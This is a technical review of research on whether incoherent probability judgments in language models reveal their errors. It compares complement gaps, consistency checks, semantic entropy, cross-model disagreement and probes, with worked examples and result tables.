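Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe experiments in which people judged the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of combinations such as "A and B". The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these are

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B) - P(A \vee B),$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A) - P(A \vee B).$$

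On average, $Z_1$ was close to zero in people's answers, but $Z_3$ was clearly positive. They differ because $Z_1$ adds two probabilities and subtracts two, while $Z_3$ adds two and subtracts only one. In sums with two more positive terms than negative ones, the deviation from zero was about twice as large as for $Z_3$.

One theory, called the Bayesian Sampler, explains this by supposing that people's beliefs are coherent but their answers shrink toward 0.5. A person imagines $N$ instances of the situation, counts how often the event happens, and moderates the count with a prior of strength $\beta$. If the underlying belief is $\theta$, the average answer is

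$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, the average answer is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$, so it is 0.82 for a belief of 0.9. The extra 0.1 cancels in $Z_1$, but in $Z_3$ it is added twice and subtracted once, leaving a deviation of 0.1.

The shrinkage cancels in a complement pair because the two average answers, $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$ and $0.8\,(1-\theta) + 0.1$, add up to 1. If the theory is right, the complement gap does not measure the main bias in human probability judgments, however strong that bias is.

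Individual pairs would still have gaps, because the imagined instances vary. In the same example, the standard deviation of an answer is 0.14 for a belief of 0.5 and 0.06 for a belief of 0.95. People's repeated judgments also vary most near 0.5. Gaps from this source are therefore largest for beliefs near 0.5, so one could tell where they are largest from the stated probabilities alone.

Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. All four models deviated from coherence in the same pattern as people. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was coherent. The pattern alone does not prove that the models reason as people do, since a model that always answered 0.5 would also have a $Z_1$ of zero and a $Z_3$ of 0.5. The events were set in 2025, after the study, so Zhu and Griffiths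 could not test whether the less coherent answers were also less accurate.

Decision analysts have also proposed combining human forecasts by giving more weight to people whose answers are more coherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability less. This helps if coherent people tend to be better forecasters, but each weight applies to all of a person's forecasts, so it doesn't identify which ones are unreliable. Similarly, most research on language models doesn't identify which of a model's forecasts are unreliable.

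### Comparing forecasters with each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposed testing forecasts for consistency when nobody can yet test them for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues asked whether consistency also indicates accuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all had resolved by late August 2024, so each forecaster had a Brier score for accuracy and a consistency score for each of ten rules.

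The table gives the correlation between forecasters' arbitrage scores, which measure violations, and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. The third column shows whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would pass the check.

| Check | Rule | Does 0.5 pass? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
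| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings are equal | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the bounds set by P and Q | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the bounds set by P and Q | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
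| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The negation check predicted forecasters' accuracy moderately well on market questions. On news questions the correlation reversed, and forecasters with larger complement gaps tended to be more accurate. The conditional probability check predicted accuracy well on both sets.

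On news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the only three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 0.5. Two of them also have the highest correlations on market questions. This may be because weaker forecasters stay too close to 0.5, which worsens their Brier scores and makes them fail these checks but not the others. The complement gap would miss this same shrinkage toward 0.5 in people. But with ten checks and few forecasters, the pattern could be a coincidence.

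Every figure in the table is imprecise because there were so few forecasters. With twelve forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, and a correlation of −0.36 has an interval from about −0.77 to 0.27. The apparent contradiction between the two negation results may be mostly noise.

Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' Brier scores also correlated with their error rates on part of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark unrelated to forecasting, at 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions. On market questions, the negation check was therefore hardly more informative about forecasting accuracy than these error rates.

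Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy when comparing models. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next return falling in a certain range. Because they know how the events are related, they can measure incoherence as the distance from a model's answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

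Coherence varied far more than accuracy. The incoherence measure ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the correlation between incoherence and Brier score follows from arithmetic. If a set of 14 answers has an incoherence of 0.199, making it coherent requires changing at least one answer by at least that much. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total penalty by at least $0.199^2$, or about 0.04. That is about 0.003 per event, a noticeable part of the 0.019 range in Brier scores.

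Leaked outcomes could also produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that tests on past events are hard to trust because information about the outcomes can reach the model in many ways. A model that has memorized the outcome can answer 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for its complement, which is perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. Some of the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested were trained on data from after the dates in question.

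### Why these correlations don't show which answer to doubt

A correlation between models can help someone choose a model, but it may not help someone who already uses one decide which of its answers to check.

Suppose three models have average absolute gaps of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, and get 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers wrong. Gap and error rate then have a correlation of exactly 1 across the models. But if each model's gap is the same on every question, perhaps because the model adds a fixed amount to every probability, the gap cannot separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5 for all three.

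The reverse is also possible. Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers wrong and has a gap of 0.40 on those and zero on the rest. Another gets 20% wrong and has a gap of 0.10 on those and zero on the rest. The AUROC is 1 for both models, yet the more accurate model has the larger average gap, 0.04 compared with 0.02. So the gap could distinguish each model's wrong answers from its right ones well, even with the negative correlation on news questions.

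Within-model evidence has to come from comparing a single model's answers with each other. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's finding that totals over rival answers were higher for wrong answers is based on such a comparison, but the results in the table above are not.

### Repairing incoherent forecasts

If incoherence causes inaccuracy, making a model's forecasts coherent should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system built on GPT-4o-mini. It generates questions related to the original one and asks the model for a probability for each, including the original. It then adjusts the probabilities to the coherent values a trader would move them to if they were market prices, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. It can also repeat the procedure, starting from the adjusted probabilities.

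Adjusting forecasts to fit a consistency rule made them more consistent on that rule, most of all for negation, but did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or lower the Brier score. Adjusted forecasts can also still break the rule they were adjusted to fit. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the system returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, so the two forecasts still differ.

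This result is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a lower total penalty but allows the forecast for the original question to get worse. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its complement, and the event happens. Subtracting 0.1 from each, so that they sum to 1, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The total penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the penalty on the event rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

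In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) also adjusted a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers about 412 factual claims without retraining it. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Forcing two phrasings of the same claim to agree lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%. The loss could be noise, since the model was close to guessing. The gain is larger and fits the idea that pairing a claim with its negation cancels a response bias, while pairing it with a paraphrase does not.

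### Harder identities within one model

Potash provides the most direct evidence within a model that incoherence in probability judgments goes with error. The test uses the law of total probability, mentioned earlier as the rule about hidden causes. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and its past record gives a clue to which. The correct probability that one particular source is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

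$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The model answers each part in a separate session and also gives the overall probability directly. The residual is the difference, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the probability computed from the answers to the parts. A model that got every part right but answered 0.40 directly would have a residual of about 0.41.

Because Potash constructed the items, each has an exact correct probability. The table covers 130 cases per model. The second column gives the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer. The last column gives the share of cases with large residuals in which the combined parts were closer to the truth than the direct answer.

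| Model | Rank correlation | Mean error, residual up to 0.1 | Mean error, residual above 0.5 (cases) | Combined parts closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) | 64% |
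| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) | 28% |

For every model, answers with large residuals had at least twice the error of answers with small ones, though this comparison rests on only two cases for GPT and four for Opus. A large residual also didn't show which estimate to trust, since the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini but better for Haiku.

These correlations probably overstate how useful the residual is. The lower bound on error makes some of the correlation automatic. The 130 cases also mix two types of problem. In 50, the records state every probability, and in the other 80 they use words such as "usually". Across all models, the average error of the direct answer was 0.09 on the numerical cases and 0.69 on the verbal ones. Residuals were generally larger on the verbal cases too. Marking whether a problem used words or numbers would therefore predict errors fairly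 well, and the residual is useful only if it predicts them better.

Potash asked about 83 of the cases in three wordings each, to separate noise from incoherence that persists across wordings. Suppose the residuals for one case are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.4 and their variance is 0.01. Subtracting a third of the variance from the squared mean gives 0.157, whose square root is about 0.40, so nearly all of the residual persists. Residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.21. The same calculation gives −0.06, so they show no sign of persistent incoherence. Averaging the results over all the cases, Potash detected persistent incoherence in four of the seven models, although it was slight in GPT.

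In those four models, the persistent incoherence mostly varied from case to case instead of going in one direction. This variation is useful for an uncertainty score, because a constant offset could not separate good answers from bad ones. But the correlations with error use only the first wording, so they don't show whether persistent incoherence or wording noise predicts the errors.

A residual can also expose a specific mistake. In one problem, the task is to find the fraction of batteries that would keep their capacity if all of them used the slow charger. The correct answer is 0.605, but DeepSeek gave 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that actually used the slow charger. The two rates differ because workers did not choose the chargers at random. DeepSeek answered every part of the calculation correctly in separate sessions, and combining those answers gives exactly 0.605.

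These results don't support the plain complement gap as a measure of uncertainty, because the models made these errors even though their simple sums were almost always close to 1, with a median discrepancy of at most 0.02 for every model. The errors also come from faulty reasoning or different readings of words like "usually" rather than missing facts.

Dragonevskiy reports that Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but its answers about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer were almost as incoherent as possible. Dragonevskiy interprets this as incoherence about facts the model doesn't know well. However, the 3-billion-parameter version had a median incoherence of zero on the same comparisons, and the smaller model is unlikely to know more geography.

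### Separate chats and shared chats

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much more incoherence in simple checks than Potash did. They used questions from the ForecastBench benchmark about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film will get at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should be no more probable than a broader event that includes it.

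When the models answered each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered all the questions in one chat, the share of incoherent sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell sharply for the older Qwen 2.5 32B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but do not use a common set of probabilities across chats.

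Asking a model equivalent questions in the same chat hides the disagreement that an uncertainty score would measure. This happened when GPT-4 answered opposite questions together. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

Potash used separate sessions, as did Filbry and colleagues, so another difference must explain their conflicting results on simple sums. The questions may explain the conflict. Potash's problems come with records from which a model can work out the same answer each time, while a model forecasting a film's reviews must decide what information is relevant, and may decide differently in each session. The models may also explain it, since Potash's are newer. The standards differ too. Potash reports the size of the discrepancy, whereas under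 a strict standard any discrepancy permits a Dutch book, so even probabilities that add up to 1.01 are incoherent.

Filbry and colleagues also tested only ten sets per rule. If six of ten are incoherent, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The difference between separate and shared chats is large enough to be reliable despite the small samples, but comparisons between rules or models are not reliable. Filbry and colleagues didn't compare coherence with outcomes, so their results don't show whether the incoherent forecasts were worse.

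A model's training data could explain why its answers disagree across separate chats. Dragonevskiy considers a model trained on texts by two groups of writers, one that asserts a claim and one that denies it. Suppose the groups are equally large, 60% of those who assert the claim write formally, and 60% of those who deny it write casually. A model that predicts the texts perfectly would give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. More data or a larger model would not change this, because the style is evidence of which group the writer belongs to.

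In that case, the paraphrase spread reflects a dispute among writers, which may be a sensible reason to doubt the answer. But the size of the spread depends on how strongly writers' style correlates with their opinions. A dispute unrelated to style produces no spread, and neither does a misconception that nearly all writers share.

Andrews and Sarkar varied the information they gave GPT-OSS-120B about each stock, which gives a rough test of whether incoherence falls as information increases. Adding a table of how many past returns fell in each range reduced incoherence, but naming the company increased it, and adding a news headline increased it substantially. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also increased it. Incoherence here seems to depend more on how distracting the prompt is than on how much information it contains. Repeating the prompt would not have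 revealed the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

### Training models to be coherent

Incoherence is easy to use as a training signal because measuring it requires no correct answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing a model by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against its stated probabilities. A computer can calculate this profit efficiently from the logical relations between the questions. Because coherence does not guarantee accuracy, Andrews proposes the penalty only as a supplement to other training.

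In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Naming the century of a composer's death, for example, cannot be harder than naming the year. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. Training with a penalty for Dutch books on four types of related questions made models more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those used in training.

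The effect of penalizing incoherence on a model's accuracy depends on the rest of the training. Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions, with and without a penalty for incoherence between a claim and its negation and between question formats. In the first experiment, the median complement gap on new claims was 0.47 before training, 0.66 after training on the facts alone and 0.006 with the penalty. But two of the four runs with the penalty produced useless models. Some models ended up giving 0.5 for everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

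Neither outcome incurs any penalty. The second is worse for users, because when a model is certain of false claims, they can't detect the errors from either its gaps or its confidence. Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs remained stable, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the penalty.

However, these models still got about 15% of new facts wrong, even though their median gap was only 0.003. In the earlier model of the two answers, the penalty pushes the bias $b$ and the noise $e_1$ and $e_2$ toward zero but does not act on the mistaken belief $s$. After this training, the gap could still help identify errors only if they are concentrated among the few claims that still have sizable gaps.

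Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. They suggest having an adversary search for checks the model is likely to fail. One could also keep some types of check out of training and use only those to look for errors. That would work best if training on one rule had little effect on the others, as with ArbitrageForecaster.

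Changing a model's weights seems to have wider effects than adjusting its answers. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the penalty also reduced violations of a rule it did not cover, which concerned chains of comparisons such as A being taller than B and B taller than C. Disagreement between question formats was more persistent, falling by only about two thirds even though the penalty covered it directly. Differences between wordings may therefore remain informative for longer than complement gaps.

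Developers may weaken the signal even if they never train for coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its arbitrage violations. If this is common, complement gaps will shrink as forecasting improves, and a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not work for the next.

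## Comparison with repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling needs no paraphrases, so it doesn't risk changing the question's meaning. Disagreement between framings is therefore worth measuring only if it reveals errors that repeated sampling misses, or reveals the same errors in fewer model calls.

### What repetition measures

Sampling variance arises because a language model picks each token at random from the candidates, and its size depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. At lower temperatures it favours more likely tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so repeating the question reveals almost nothing about its uncertainty. For example, if a one-token answer has a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative has 0.3, the model gives the more likely answer in about 84% of runs at a temperature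 of 0.5.

Self-consistency is simple and fairly well calibrated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) analysed 685,000 answers to science and arithmetic questions from up to 20 open-weight models. The frequency of an answer across samples was the most reliable guide to its chance of being right. The models' stated confidence was biased and correlated poorly with correctness.

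Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models 130 prompts five times each, covering arithmetic, general knowledge and formatting instructions. The five answers disagreed for 99 of the 520 pairs of model and prompt, and the majority answer was wrong in 62% of those. For the other 421 pairs, all five answers agreed, and only 9.5% were wrong. Disagreement was a strong warning sign, but it was absent for 40 of the 101 errors.

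A score that only measures how much the five answers differ cannot distinguish those 40 errors from the 381 unanimous right answers. Even if it ranked the other 61 errors above every right answer, its AUROC over all 520 cases could not exceed 0.78.

Arana and colleagues attribute the unanimous errors to misconceptions, but some may be due to the small number of runs. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five runs will all give it in about a third of cases ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), but twenty runs will all give it in only about 1%. More runs can expose errors like these, but not the ones a model makes every time.

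### The semantic entropy algorithm

Self-consistency ignores how the less common answers are distributed, and for free text it needs a rule for deciding which answers match. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which deals with both problems in three steps:

1. Run the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0.
2. Use a small language model trained to detect entailment to compare the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The small model reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself.
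3. Calculate the share $p_c$ of the answers in each group $c$, and take the entropy of the shares,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

If ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1, then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the four minority answers had all been different, the entropy would have been 1.23. Self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases. With ten answers, the highest possible entropy is 2.30, when no two mean the same.

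The requirement that each answer entail the other is strict. "He died in March 1748" entails "He died in 1748", but not the reverse, so the two answers form separate groups although they don't conflict.

The version in the formula counts answers, so it works with models that return only text. The 2023 version weighted each answer by the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Wang and Zhang credit the counting version to a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, who presented semantic entropy as a way to detect hallucinations.

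Kuhn and colleagues tested that earlier version on OPT, a family of models that predate ChatGPT, with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, which consists of conversations about passages of text. For the largest model, ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than P(True) and entropy without grouping. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66.

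Grouping by meaning helps only if the model can express one answer in several ways. Arana and colleagues found that it had no measurable advantage over the plain entropy of the extracted answers, but those answers were numbers, option letters, or a record of whether the output followed an instruction.

### Where the two signals part

Suppose we ask a model when a composer died, using two wordings of the question and sampling five answers to each. The correct year is 1748. The hypothetical answers below show four possible patterns.

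| Pattern | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Entropy, wording 1 | Paraphrase spread | Entropy, all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1748 five times | 1748 five times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error under one wording | 1752 five times | 1748 five times | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Guess between two years | 1752 three times, 1748 twice | 1752 three times, 1748 twice | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Error under both wordings | 1752 five times | 1752 five times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

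Repeating the first wording would miss the error in the second row, and paraphrase spread alone would miss the guess in the third. The entropy of all ten answers detects both. It equals the average entropy within each wording plus a term for the effect of the wording:

$$H(\text{answer}) = \mathbb{E}_W\big[H(\text{answer} \mid W)\big] + I(\text{answer}; W).$$

This splits entropy in the same way that variance can be split into variance within wordings and variance between them. The last term is never negative, so the entropy of answers pooled across wordings is at least as high as the average entropy from repeating each wording separately. Pooling improves the AUROC only if it generally raises entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones.

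Under the ideal assumptions of Yang and colleagues, rewording a question recovers the model's own probability for an answer. Repeating the question at a temperature of 1 estimates the same probability, so in this case rewording could replace sampling but would add no information to it.

### A comparison on recent models

The June 2026 evaluation by Wang and Zhang covers 24 methods, 11 of which score an answer by comparing it with other answers. Nine of these repeat the question, while the other two, SPUQ (by Gao and colleagues) and Inverse-Entropy, reword it. SPUQ measures how similar the answers are to the original answer. Inverse-Entropy also uses the similarity of the rewordings to each other.

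The table shows the AUROC averaged over the evaluation's four models, with 500 questions from each dataset. SelfCheckGPT measures how often repeated answers contradict the answer being scored. The last two rows use a different method, which asks the model to list candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
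|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, five repeats | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy, five repeats | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| SPUQ, five wordings | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inverse-Entropy, five wordings | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Candidate list, one call | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| Candidate list, five repeats | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.825 |

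On average across the datasets, SelfCheckGPT ranked first of the eleven methods, SPUQ sixth, semantic entropy tenth and Inverse-Entropy last. But the two methods that reword the question were the best on TriviaQA and the worst on CoQA. CoQA's questions are often short follow-ups that depend on the conversation so far, so rewording may easily distort them, though the evaluation did not test this explanation.

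Rewording also did better than repeated sampling on GPT-5-mini, so its benefit is not limited to old models. Averaged over the three datasets, SPUQ had an AUROC of 0.769 and Inverse-Entropy 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the best method based on repeats and 0.717 for semantic entropy. But GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, so its results there depend on only about 25 errors.

The way a method compares answers mattered as much as whether it reworded the question. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use the same repeated samples, but their averages differ by 0.022. SPUQ compares answers by vector similarity, which can miss a conflict between two dates such as 1748 and 1752. A method that also uses vector similarity, but repeats the question without rewording it, averaged 0.765, or 0.011 less than SPUQ. This difference is a rough estimate of what rewording adds, because the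 two formulas also differ in other ways. Rewording the question and then checking the answers for contradictions might work better than either SPUQ or SelfCheckGPT, but Wang and Zhang did not try it.

The candidate list is competitive with all of these methods. One call did about as well as five wordings, even though it cannot produce a gap because the prompt requires the probabilities to add up to 1. SteerConf had the best average, 0.826. It repeats the question in the same wording with instructions to be more or less cautious, then combines the stated confidences with the agreement between answers. Because the score includes stated confidence, varying the instructions may not be enough to explain the result. SteerConf and the candidate list also choose their own answers, so their AUROCs are based on slightly different errors from those of the eleven methods.

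The evaluation provides less evidence about complement gaps, because none of the 24 methods compares a claim with its literal negation. DINCO, which compares an answer with its rivals, averaged 0.817. However, Wang and Zhang used a simplified version in which the model lists five candidates and their confidences in one prompt, so the result does not test disagreement between separate sessions.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.692, compared with about 0.79 for a single candidate list. A model may repeat the same misconception in every sample. The evaluation did not test SPUQ on this dataset, so it doesn't show whether rewording the questions would have exposed such errors.

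### Cost per question

Wang and Zhang rate the cost of semantic entropy and SPUQ as "medium". But counting only answers leaves out the calls needed to reword the question. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, one call writes all the rewordings and another call checks each of them, so five rewordings require six calls in addition to the five that answer them. These extra calls add relatively little computation if each answer involves long reasoning, and an operator who asks the same questions repeatedly can reuse the rewordings.

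Semantic entropy also requires extra computation, but not much. Ten answers form at most 45 pairs, and the algorithm needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues report that each comparison takes much less time than generating one token with the main model.

Making better use of a few samples can save more computation than either method uses, as DINCO's result against 100 samples suggested. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) group sampled answers by meaning and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question with a "none of the above" option. They use the probability the model gives to an option's letter as the confidence in that answer. With Qwen2.5-32B, two samples besides the answer being scored were enough to compete with methods that used up to sixteen.

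Grouping matters because equivalent options would otherwise split the probability between them. With eight extra samples, removing the grouping lowered the same model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.940 to 0.874. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. Cao and colleagues did not test rewording, but their result shows that semantic entropy is a fairly weak baseline for users who can see those probabilities.

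### Changing the model instead of the wording

Another way to look for errors that a model repeats is to ask a different model. In April 2026, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. They calculated three quantities for each question:

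- self-disagreement, which is 1 minus the average similarity between one model's own answers;
- total disagreement, which is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of all five models;
- cross-model disagreement, which is the total minus the self-disagreement.

For example, a model's answers might have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.55 to the answers of the five models. Self-disagreement is then 0.05 and the total is 0.45, with cross-model disagreement accounting for the other 0.40.

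The researchers compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC was 0.582 for self-disagreement and 0.733 for total disagreement on HotpotQA, and 0.774 and 0.817 on TriviaQA. Total disagreement also did better on the other eight tasks, though each task had only 100 questions.

They also looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, pooled across all the tasks. Among these, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it flagged errors that repeated sampling had missed. It separated right from wrong less well among answers with more self-disagreement.

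In a separate test on TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 increased the average AUROC for self-disagreement from 0.740 to 0.772, still below the 0.886 obtained with one answer from each of the five models.

By itself, however, cross-model disagreement performed worse than self-disagreement on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.600 compared with 0.774. Cross-model disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer. If several answers are acceptable, as with summaries of an article, models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

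#### Whether rewording does the same job

In theory, rewording a question should reveal only some of the errors that a second language model can reveal. In the earlier analysis of two framings, a mistaken belief $s$ cancelled because it was the same under both. If a second model has a different belief $s'$, the difference $s - s'$ appears as disagreement. The second model can therefore expose a misconception that the first holds under every wording. Neither method can expose a misconception that all the models share.

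The results on TruthfulQA fit this account, because adding other models helped less there than on any other task, with a gain of 0.024. Hamidieh and colleagues instead suggest that the gain was small because many TruthfulQA questions have several valid answers.

They also tried replacing the other companies' models with copies of the original model that had random noise added to less important parts of the weights. These copies presumably keep most of the original's mistaken beliefs, as the model itself does when a prompt is reworded. The copies sometimes improved the AUROC, but less overall than different models did. This suggests that independent training matters more than a small disturbance, but it is only indirect evidence about rewording, which the study did not test.

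On TriviaQA, the gain of 0.043 from changing models in the main comparison is similar to the gains of 0.03 to 0.04 that Cox and colleagues got from rewording with GPT-3.5. The two studies used different models and scores, so the similarity doesn't show that the methods are equally good or that they detect the same errors. A better test would be to check, on questions where all of a model's repeated answers agree, whether paraphrase spread is larger when the answer is wrong.

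Rewording is more practical than querying several models because it requires only one. On a single graphics processor, generating ten answers to each TriviaQA question with one model took 244 seconds in total, while generating two answers with each of five models took 392 seconds because the processor had to load each model in turn. Running the five models in parallel on five processors cut the time to about 78 seconds. Someone who uses several commercial models avoids the loading time but has to send each question to several companies.

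### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Disagreement between wordings adds information to repeated sampling but doesn't replace it. In Cox and colleagues' equal-budget test, the variance within wordings was about as informative as the variance between them, so a score that used only the differences between wordings would have missed useful information.

A user who can generate only five answers to a question can capture variation from both wording and sampling by asking it in five wordings, once each, at a temperature above 0. The user can't tell which source caused a particular disagreement, but doesn't need to know this to decide which answers to check.

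The case for using calls on rewordings is strongest for short factual questions that make sense without context. It is weak for questions that are hard to reword faithfully, as the results on CoQA suggest. A call to a different model is probably more useful than another rewording if the main concern is an error that the model makes every time. Complement gaps haven't been compared with the sampling methods above, although measuring the gap between two stated probabilities takes only two calls, fewer than any of those methods.

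## Comparison with probes of internal activations

Framing gaps and repeated sampling both rely on the answers a model gives. A probe uses the model's activations as it produces a single answer, so scoring a new question takes very little extra computation. But someone has to train the probe first, usually on questions with known answers, and it may work only on questions like those.

### How to train a probe

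The usual recipe for a probe that predicts correctness has five steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the model's activations at one token of the answer. Most use the last token, because a language model processes text from left to right and only the last position has access to all of it.
3. For each layer of the network, they fit a linear classifier to these activations.
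4. They choose the layer whose classifier works best on a second set of questions.
5. They test that classifier on a third set.

The classifier is normally a logistic regression,

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers. With that many weights, a linear classifier can usually fit a thousand answers perfectly even if their labels are random, so only new questions show whether it has found anything.

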